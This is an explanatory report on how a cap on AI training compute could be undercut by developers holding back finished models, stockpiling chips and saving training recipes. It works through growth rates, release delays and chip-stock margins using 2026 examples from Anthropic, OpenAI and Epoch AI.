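# Storing AI capability under a cap on training compute: unreleased models, chip stockpiles and ready-made methods

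## What a cap on training compute limits and what it leaves free

A cap on training compute is a proposed rule that would limit the compute, or calculation by computer chips, that an AI developer may use to train its models. Almost every year since 2010, developers have used several times more compute on their largest models than the year before. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so some researchers hope to slow AI development by limiting this growth. A growth cap would let training compute rise by no more than a set factor per period. The amount a developer may use in one period is its allowance. No such cap is in force anywhere.

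A developer could obey a growth cap while preparing to go much faster later. It could finish models and keep them to itself, buy more chips than it may train with, or develop better training methods and save them. Researchers use the term "overhang" for the gap between the capability a developer has now and what it could quickly reach if allowed. If the developer closes that gap fast, the result is a burst, a rise in capability much faster than the cap's designers meant to permit. Whether a growth cap can prevent a burst on its own depends first on what the cap counts.

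### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a particular arrangement. Training uses data to adjust the parameters repeatedly so that the model gets better at its task. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's speed would be the car's speed.

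Training a modern language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from an enormous and varied body of data. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on examples of particular tasks, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during post-training.

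During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at a given moment. A developer can run the model from a checkpoint or continue training it. This matters for any cap because the developer uses the compute once, and the file lasts as long as anyone keeps it.

A cap on training compute does not limit inference, which is running a trained model, whether for customers or for the developer's own work. A single request takes very little compute compared with a training run, but popular models answer requests from hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that over a model's life, inference can use far more compute than training.

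### The 0.2 OOM-a-year proposal

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) sets out the most concrete published growth cap. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so growth of 0.2 OOM a year means multiplying by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year. At that rate, training compute doubles every 18 months and grows a hundredfold every decade. Nardo put the actual growth rate at the time at 0.5 OOM a year, which would bring a 100,000-fold rise in a decade. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts growth from 2010 to 2024 higher still, at four to five times a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOM.

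Nardo starts the schedule at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, about the size of the largest runs that year. The limit for year Y is then

log₁₀(limit) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022).

For 2026 the schedule allows 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nardo deliberately did not start the schedule on the day of the agreement, because anyone who wanted a looser cap would then gain by dragging out the talks. As a result, when Nardo published the schedule, it was already too tight to allow GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an amount the schedule does not permit until March 2029. Nardo accepted this, arguing that the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT and that faster growth would bring little extra benefit.

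The gap has since widened. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including post-training, though one reply points out that the largest may well have taken more. Nardo's schedule does not reach 10²⁶ FLOP until 2032. A cap that governments adopted now would presumably start from a higher base, so the growth rate is the part of the proposal that is still relevant in practice.

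Nardo offered the figure as a target for people to rally around, like the 2°C climate goal, and didn't specify a policy for reaching it. No legislature has made it law. The laws that mention training compute use it as a threshold that triggers duties for developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the European Union's AI Act, which gives developers notification, testing and reporting duties when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers that meet those duties may train models of any size. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump later revoked the order. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

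The proposals for "pacing" AI that appeared in late 2026 would mostly limit something other than the growth of training compute:

- Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would set a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, in the form of a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors; Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the idea and wants a longer wait.
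- OpenAI's leaders would limit how far models may exceed human ability, with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### The factors behind the total

The training compute of a run is a product of five quantities:

C = N × p × u × s × T

- N is the number of chips the developer controls.
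- p is the peak speed of each chip, in FLOP per second.
- u is the fraction of that peak the chips actually achieve, since they spend part of their time waiting for data.
- s is the share of the chips that the developer puts on the run.
- T is the length of the run, in seconds.

In the simplest case, which Heim and Koessler give, one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at peak speed for a week. More realistically, a developer with 100,000 of these chips might use a quarter of them for one training run and achieve 40% of peak speed. That run would perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach Nardo's limit for 2026 in 23 days.

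If this developer buys another 100,000 chips, N doubles, but the cap prevents C from rising. The same run now takes 12 days, or 23 days on an eighth of the chips. Because the cap limits the product, a developer can always comply by lowering s or T, and can raise both again later. By putting every chip on the run for 90 days, this developer could have performed 15 times the limit before the purchase and could perform about 31 times the limit after it. Faster chips, which raise p, have the same effect as more chips.

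The training time T has a practical limit. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. Under a tight growth cap, this limit would hardly matter to a developer with many chips, because its permitted run would finish within weeks.

Capability also depends on how well the developer uses the compute. The algorithms, settings, data and training tasks that turn compute into a capable model make up its recipe. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how much capability a recipe yields per unit of training compute, relative to a base year. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

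E = C × A

If a new recipe reaches the same capability with half the compute, A has doubled, and a run of the same size provides twice as much effective compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, or 0.4 OOM. With C held to 0.2 OOM a year, E would then grow by 0.6 OOM, a factor of four, and two thirds of that growth (in orders of magnitude) would come from better algorithms, which the cap does not limit. Without a cap, C growing four to five times a year and A growing 2.5 times would raise E by 10 to 13 times a year. On these figures, the cap slows growth in effective compute a lot, but still lets it grow about as fast as training compute alone did in the years that alarmed people.

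The nine-month figure is an estimate from a period when compute was also growing fast, and it might not hold under a cap. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute, so a strict cap could slow A. But it could also lead developers to put more effort into A, since it would be the main thing left to improve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms account for a large part of the latest gains in AI capability, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

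Nardo saw this problem and proposed a partial fix, which is to measure each model by an "effective training footprint". If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor r, the footprint of every model that uses it goes up by r. In effect, this caps E for large innovations. But somebody has to measure r and decide which innovations are major, and a hundred improvements of 2% each would multiply to a factor of about seven without any of them being major. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw training compute, but much harder to measure. The adjustment also has no effect while a developer holds an innovation back and trains no model with it.

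Neither formula includes the release date. Nardo's rule limits which models may exist, and a model kept inside the company counts as much as one on sale. A developer that trains a permitted model in January may release it the next month, after three years, or never.

### A cap on the largest run or on all training

Nardo's limit applies to each model separately. If the imaginary developer used all of its first 100,000 chips for training all year, it could produce about 62 models, each at the 2026 limit, without breaking the rule. A per-run cap therefore doesn't limit the number of runs or the smaller experiments through which a developer improves its training recipe.

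Those experiments can take up a lot of chips. To illustrate the format a company might use to report its compute use, Dean and Larsen give example figures: 64% on research and development that makes AI more capable, about a fifth on serving customers, 7% idle, and the rest on safeguards and other research. The 64% covers training, experiments on algorithms, generating data, and running models internally to support this work. A per-run cap limits only the largest single run within that 64%.

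The other design caps the developer's total training compute in a period. For the same number of FLOP, this is much tighter than a per-model cap, because the 62 models would have to share one allowance and experiments would compete with the main run for it. The developer could still put the whole allowance into one big run. Under an annual total, it could also take last year's checkpoint and train it further. This loophole is small. If the allowance grows 0.2 OOM a year, a model that received every allowance from the beginning would end up with at most 2.7 times the latest year's allowance. Nardo's per-model rule closes the loophole by counting the base model's compute toward anything built on top.

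The effect of a total cap depends heavily on which operations count as training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that there is no agreed standard, and that the usual estimates cover only the final pre-training run, omitting test runs and all post-training. The EU's AI Act counts compute cumulatively and includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text or other material that models produce for use in training. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving post-training out, since it usually took around 1% of the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They designed their counting method to pick out models for inspection, and a growth cap that used it would miss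 one of the least compute-intensive ways to raise capability.

Neither design limits N or p. A total cap probably leaves more chips free for other uses, since a developer can no longer use them for extra training runs.

### Saved capability

Some pollution laws let a company save unused permits and emit more in a later year. A developer under a growth cap can similarly keep models, chips or methods for later use. A regulator issues and records each pollution permit, but no regulator issues stored capability or knows how much of it exists.

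The first store is held-back models, which a developer has trained within its allowance but not released to the public, whether or not its own staff use them. Putting them into use takes no further training compute. The second store is the chip stock, which includes all the AI chips a developer controls, even those that now serve customers but could later train models. The developer can use these chips to serve more customers at any time, but it cannot use them for a bigger training run until the cap loosens, lapses or fails. The third store is recipes that a developer has ready but has not yet used in a full-scale run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises a similar possibility even for a complete pause on training, during which companies might generate training data early and keep it for later. A better recipe can raise capability while the cap is still in force, because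 the next permitted run will produce a more capable model.

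## Finished models that are not released

A held-back model starts as an ordinary training run. The developer uses part of its compute allowance, the regulator records the compute used, and the run produces a checkpoint. The cap does not restrict the model after that, so the developer can release it at any time. Storing the file costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive.

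### What a developer can do with a stored model

A developer can release a stored model later, or release only part of its capability. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of parameters in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has filters that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as the older model in that field, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the release. Anthropic could make some of the withheld capability available to general users at any time by loosening a filter, without any training.

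A company may also withhold a model but sell a weaker version of it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, quotes a participant who expects developers to keep their large base models and sell cheaper, distilled ones, which are smaller models trained on the large models' outputs. The participant said that selling the large model is uneconomical and that rivals with access to it could distil it themselves.

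A company's staff can use a model before it is released. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list the internal tasks that most shape a developer's later work, including AI research, machine learning engineering, testing other models, safety research and maintaining computing infrastructure. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used it widely during the later stages of its development, and the company reported that it made them four times as productive on average. All of this use is inference, so it doesn't count towards a cap on training compute.

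A held-back model can also generate training data for other models, which the developer can store like any other part of a training recipe. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly on synthetic data from other models. Whether generating the data counts toward the cap depends on how the rule defines training.

Finally, a developer can train the checkpoint further. A cap does count this training, and adding one year's compute allowance to another's gains little. But they could keep a pre-trained checkpoint for a year and then apply the newest post-training methods to it, using a small fraction of the compute that pre-training took. A stored model can therefore fall behind newer models by less than its age suggests.

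### How large a jump a delay can produce

Every held-back model came from a training run that the cap permitted. Its release may surprise the public, but it can't raise the best existing model above the path the cap allows, because the released model already existed. A developer with ten stored models can't give the public a bigger jump in capability than the best of the ten would give alone. The size of that jump depends on how much more capable the newest model is than the last public one.

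Suppose a developer keeps training better models as the cap permits, but releases nothing for nine months. Its training compute grows by 1.6 times a year. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by 3 times a year, which is a little faster than the estimate of 2.5 times given earlier. Effective compute then grows by 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 times a year. When the developer releases its newest model, the public sees effective compute jump by a factor of

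(1.6 × 3)^0.75 = 4.8^0.75 ≈ 3.2.

Training compute contributes a factor of 1.4 and better recipes contribute 2.3. With the lower estimate for efficiency, the jump would be 2.8 times.

This assumes that the developer releases its newest model. If it releases one it finished nine months ago, the public gets what it could have had then. The jump comes when the developer suddenly shortens the delay. If it always waits nine months, the public sees the same steady growth nine months late, with no jump.

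The table shows the same calculation for other delays. The last column assumes that there is no cap and that training compute grows 4.5 times a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2010 to 2024.

| Delay before release | Jump under the cap | Jump without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 3 months | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| 7 months | 2.5× | 4.6× |
| 9 months | 3.2× | 7.0× |
| 2 years | 23× | about 180× |

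A cap therefore makes any given delay in release less disruptive, though a two-year delay would still be a shock. How much this matters depends on the cap's purpose. Nardo wanted to give the economy years to absorb each new wave of AI, and a model affects most of the economy only after its release, so storing unreleased models partly defeats that purpose. If the aim is instead to stop developers from building something they can't control, the important date is when the model was built, which the cap already governed. Releasing the model then adds users, some of whom may misuse it, but no new capability.

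Internal use is more worrying because it can advance the frontier. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. If a held-back model did this for algorithms alone, efficiency would grow by 9 times a year, and effective compute would grow by 7.4 times in nine months. That is slightly more than the 7.0 times in the table's last column, so the faster research would make up for everything the cap took away. The developer's best model would actually be that much stronger, even though every training run stayed within the allowance.

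Anthropic's models had not reached that point in the first half of 2026, according to the company's own assessments. In April it judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model's gains exceeded the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. In June it judged that Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at AI research and development. These judgements are consistent with the fourfold rise in staff productivity, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments to run, and experiments take chips. Unlike a cap on the largest run, a cap on total training compute would lengthen that wait.

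Outsiders disagree about how much weight to give Anthropic's figures. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems by June 2026, up from low single digits before early 2025. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that this shows the technology is helpful but not a great leap. The share of code is a poor measure of research speed, since a model could write nearly all the code while people still decide what to try.

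A developer gets this speed-up whether or not it sells the model, but holding the model back keeps the speed-up from its rivals. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with sole access to a system that can meaningfully accelerate research has every reason to guard it. Anthropic also limits some of this research help in a public model, Fable 5. Some of the model's filters detect requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building pre-training systems or designing AI chips, and an Opus model answers those requests instead. Anthropic says it does this because it doesn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. A rule requiring prompt release would therefore not, on its own, give outsiders the same research help that Anthropic's staff have.

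### How long developers have held models

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. According to *AI Researchers' Views*, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further adjustment before the release. At the growth rates in the example, a seven-month gap would be worth a factor of 2.5.

The record for 2026 is harder to sum up in one number, because developers now release models in stages. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI seems to have used GPT-5.5 internally before its public release, as Anthropic seems to have done with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A developer may also keep a model internal for its whole lifetime, and Mythos Preview came close to this. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the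 company's own systems. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it published a safety report and gave a small number of partners access for cyber defence. The general public never got Mythos Preview. A newer model, Fable 5, became public on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview, and the public version still had filters on cybersecurity.

The clearest example of a company having a stronger model than the one it released is OpenAI in September 2026. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to its paying users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the company was already using a stronger one internally. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal model that the equations of fluid motion can break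 down in finite time, which settled a question open for roughly 90 years. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that others had solved two famous problems. Encouraged by these and by a "step change in performance" in its internal model, it set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems. They reached the proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours.

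The internal model was much stronger than Astra, at least in mathematics. It solved up to nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems, about three times Astra's best result, according to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026). This difference can't be compared with the factor of 3.2, because a pass rate on open problems doesn't convert into effective compute. The result does point to a weakness in the example, which assumes smooth progress. If progress comes in steps, a delay of a few weeks that spans a step can leave a large gap.

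It isn't clear how long that gap lasted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the company's next frontier model, which came out on 17 November. If that is the September model behind the proof, or a descendant of it, the gap lasted at least 11 weeks. If not, the September model may still be unreleased.

Anthropic then made holding back models a general policy. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes this training delay as a pause in release, but the distinction matters under a cap. A company adds to its store of finished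 models if it keeps training during a release pause, but not if it postpones training.

These are single cases, and the larger datasets measure something else:

- GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records how much later Europeans got a model than other users did, and not how long the developer had held it. In the first five months of 2026 it found no publicly released model that a developer had delayed in or withheld from the EU or UK, though several models went only to selected organisations.
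- The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists how long outside testers had access before release. An AI model did most of the research, with spot checks by the blogger. Such a period can only give a minimum for the time a developer held a model, and for many models nobody has published one.

Better data would have to come from the developers, but the law requires them to disclose little. California requires them to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state every quarter, and the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how a developer uses each model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. Kwon and Casper (2026) studied rules that governments enacted or proposed in 2025. They found that some apply only to models offered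 outside the company, while others exempt research without clearly distinguishing it from everyday internal use. OpenAI now voluntarily publishes some information in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a chapter on how it deployed the models internally.

Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosures that would come close to measuring the gap. Developers would report how far their internal models differ from their public ones, what share of the company's internal inference runs on the internal models, and how those models score on a few standard tests. They would report new scores at every major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The researchers concede that publicly disclosing a sudden shift of compute towards internal use could push rivals to speed up too. They would send the sensitive figures to regulators or auditors and publish only summaries.

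For now, the best evidence on how the gap will change is researchers' opinions. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in the interview study, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and interviewees also named pressures against keeping models internal, such as the need to earn money, leaks by staff and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

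### Why developers wait, and what it costs them

Developers can have good reasons to hold models back that are unrelated to evading a cap. Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic gave it to defenders first because general access could also have helped attackers, and noted that its own safety policy didn't require it to do so. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) gives similar reasons for the November pause, namely better testing and protection against misuse. Amodei argues more generally that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A cap that treated every delay as evasion would punish developers who hold models back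 for safety.

Scientific American reports that sceptics see business strategy in Anthropic's startling announcements, which the magazine says include the decision to withhold Mythos. The magazine notes that the company called for the option of an industry-wide slowdown days after filing confidentially to go public. A business motive does not rule out others.

Delaying a release costs money, but it is hard to say how much. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement in November, so investors didn't seem to mind. But the announcement also covered the training delay, moving staff to safety work and a proposal for new laws, so the rise is weak evidence about the cost of the release pause alone.

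For most developers, the larger drawback of holding back a finished model is probably that it goes out of date. Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A developer that held back a leading model for nine months could well find that rivals were giving away a better one.

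A cap that applied to everyone would reduce this problem. Without a cap, effective compute in the example grows by 13.5 times a year, so a four-month lead amounts to a factor of about 2.4. At the capped rate of 4.8 times a year, a follower would need six and a half months to close the same gap. A developer holding back a model would therefore lose its lead more slowly, and the eventual jump would be smaller. This wouldn't apply if some rivals were in countries that had not adopted the cap.

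The other danger is theft, since anyone who copies the parameters gets the whole model without spending any training compute. A trillion-parameter model takes up only two terabytes. Charnock and colleagues list theft and sabotage among the risks of internal models, and Amodei cited the security of the model's parameters as a main reason for the November training delay. Withholding a model doesn't remove this risk, but it prevents outsiders from distilling the model through ordinary access.

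Testing and use overlap. During the six weeks before any partner got Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff were both checking the model for dangers and working with it. Some of the problems in the company's safety process came to light only through that use. An outsider could not tell from the two dates alone how much of the time went into safety and how much into building the next model. What the staff did in the meantime is better evidence. In recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and it is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on the capabilities of later ones, which would keep testing apart from that research for two weeks.

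## Chips bought before they are needed for training

Unlike a held-back model, a chip doesn't use any of the training allowance until it trains something, so a developer can buy as many chips as it can afford. But chips are much harder to store than models, because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, need a building and a lot of electricity, and lose value every year.

### Idle chips and working chips

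Some of a developer's chips may be idle, in a warehouse or in a rack without power. Others are working, mostly for customers.

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents. A chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of these were running by then. If it takes six months, about 12 million were. That would leave 4 to 8 million idle because they had not yet been installed, and even 4 million is more than twice OpenAI's total of about 1.7 million. The lag may be getting shorter. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months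 in May 2025 and "within weeks" by late that year.

Most AI chips in use don't belong to the leading AI developers or run their models. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest was used for other work, such as running smaller companies' models and selecting adverts and videos for social media users. A developer can rent some of these chips, so its potential reserve is larger than what it controls today. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that rival developer xAI had built to train its own models.

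### Moving working chips to training

Each copy of a model can need only a few chips to serve customers. In an example from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can hold all of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and serve hundreds of users at once. A large training run, by contrast, spreads a single calculation over thousands of racks. The chips must combine their adjustments to the parameters at every step before continuing, so slow links between racks delay the entire run. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the growth of training compute has relied mainly on larger single systems, which now contain more than 100,000 chips. A company that only wants to serve customers can save money by leaving out much of the network between racks.

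Training also needs more memory than serving. In Epoch AI's example, serving takes half a byte per parameter, or 500 gigabytes for the model. Training typically takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes, because the chips must also store the latest adjustments and running averages of earlier ones. That is more than the rack's 13.4 terabytes. The developer can spread the model over several racks, but then it needs the fast links again.

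Chips that are good at serving models may be less good at training them. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so serving speed often depends on memory speed. Training depends more on arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. The arithmetic figure is the better guide to how much more training the chips could do.

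Stockpiled chips also have to be in the right place. In *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, Anthony (2026) reports that SambaNova, a chip company, is selling air-cooled inference racks for existing telecoms and shared data centres because large new ones take too long to build. A developer could hardly use chips scattered across such sites for a huge pre-training run, but they could still help with reinforcement learning, since much of that work is inference.

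Finally, the training software has to work on the chips. Anthropic rents Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which need different software. Combining all three in one training run would be much harder than using one type.

How long a switch takes depends mostly on which of these are missing. The estimates below are rough and come from related tasks. For example, Epoch AI notes that Google Cloud takes reservations for chips between six hours and three days ahead.

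| Where the chips are | What a large run still needs | Likely time before it can start |
|---|---|---|
| In a large, well-connected cluster, serving customers | Moving the customers off and loading the training software | Hours to days |
| In a warehouse, with powered space available | Installation | Weeks to three months |
| In small, scattered sites | Moving the chips and building a network | Months |
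| In a warehouse, with no powered space | A new data centre | One to three years |

The run itself then takes weeks or months, and the developer may want to do smaller test runs first.

### How the unused margin grows

Sales and stock grow at different rates, and it is easy to confuse them. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The installed stock is everything buyers have accumulated so far. It grew by an average of 3.3 times a year from 2022, Epoch AI estimates, and by about 3 times in 2025. In the year to mid-2026 the growth was 2.6 times. (These figures count chips sold, including those not yet running.)

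After a surge in sales, the stock of chips grows faster than sales for a while, and then the two rates converge. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. If they buy 2.5 times as many in 2026, they will add 33 million and the stock will reach 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier.

For a cap, the stock matters more, because a developer can train with every chip it has and not just the newest ones. Let M be the largest run a developer's chips could perform, divided by the largest run the cap allows. If the chip stock grows by a factor h each year and the allowance by a factor g, then after t years

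M(t) = M(0) × (h/g)^t.

The table gives (h/g)^t for Nardo's cap of 0.2 OOM a year, so g is 1.58.

| Yearly growth in chips, h | Where the figure comes from | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | Spending on chips stops growing | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 2.6 | World stock, year to mid-2026 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 12 |
| 3.3 | World stock, average since 2022 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 39 |
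| 4 | OpenAI's chips, 2024 and 2025 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 16 | about 100 |

If the cap allowed no growth (g = 1), growth of 2.6 times a year would multiply the margin by almost 18 in three years.

The 3.3 row also fits the largest single data centre. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to growing 3.3 times a year. This growth may matter more than growth in total computing power, since a very large training run is much easier to do at one site than across several.

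The growth in the last row can't continue for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Within five years they would have about 80% of it, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production. A cap might also lower h, because a company that can't train bigger models has one less reason to buy chips.

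The starting margin, M(0), is already large. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, a million of them would perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 reportedly took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a cap starting at that level would give Anthropic a margin of 31 on the first day. With growth of 2.6 times a year, the margin would be nearly 140 three years later. These figures optimistically assume that all the chips could work together. About half a million H100-equivalents were at a single site in Indiana, and those alone would give a starting margin of about 16.

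The first row of the table is relevant to a debate in the comments on Nardo's post. One reader wanted the cap to rise slightly faster than hardware progress, since a cap that only kept pace would leave a constant overhang for someone to exploit. The 0.2 OOM cap barely meets this condition. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. If the world spent the same amount on chips every year, the stock would eventually grow by about 49% a year, a little slower than the cap. But the difference is so small that the cap would take more than 50 years to close a 31-fold margin.

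AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a margin like this has no effect as long as the cap holds and nobody can evade it. But evasion gets easier as the stock grows, because an illegal run needs a smaller share of the chips and is easier to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which was 0.2% of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and the permitted run by only 1.58, the share needed for a run at the limit shrinks by a factor of 1.6 every year.

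### Stockpiles so far

The closest precedent for buying chips ahead of a rule comes from China. American export controls barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there, so it designed slower ones that complied. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold these chips legally from late 2022 to October 2023, and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. Chinese buyers had good reason to expect the rules to tighten.

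Sales of the H800, one of the slower chips, rose from about 7,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 32,000 in the second and 57,000 in the third. New controls came in October, and sales fell to 20,000 in the fourth quarter. Spending on a later chip, the H20, also rose every quarter, from $1.8 billion in early 2024 to $4.4 billion in early 2025, then fell to $1.9 billion and $0.2 billion in the next two quarters.

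Chinese purchases before the deadline seem to have grown about as fast as everyone else's, so they are weaker evidence of a rush than they first appear. H800 sales rose 76% between the second and third quarters of 2023, while sales of the H100 and H200, which Nvidia couldn't sell in China, rose 72%. In the first quarter of 2025, spending on the H20 grew by 10% and spending on all the AI chips in the data grew by 9%. A short rush might not show up in this data, because Epoch AI estimates these sales partly by dividing Nvidia's total revenue among its chips. The data also doesn't include how many of the chips buyers used straight away.

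The high price Chinese firms paid for performance is stronger evidence of how much they wanted chips. An H20 gave about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100, yet they bought roughly 960,000 H20s in 2024, with the combined arithmetic capacity of 144,000 H100s. Epoch AI also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia, which suggests that some buyers turned to smuggling.

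Some companies have idle chips because they lack the electricity to run them. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who say manufacturers are making more chips than there are places to put them.

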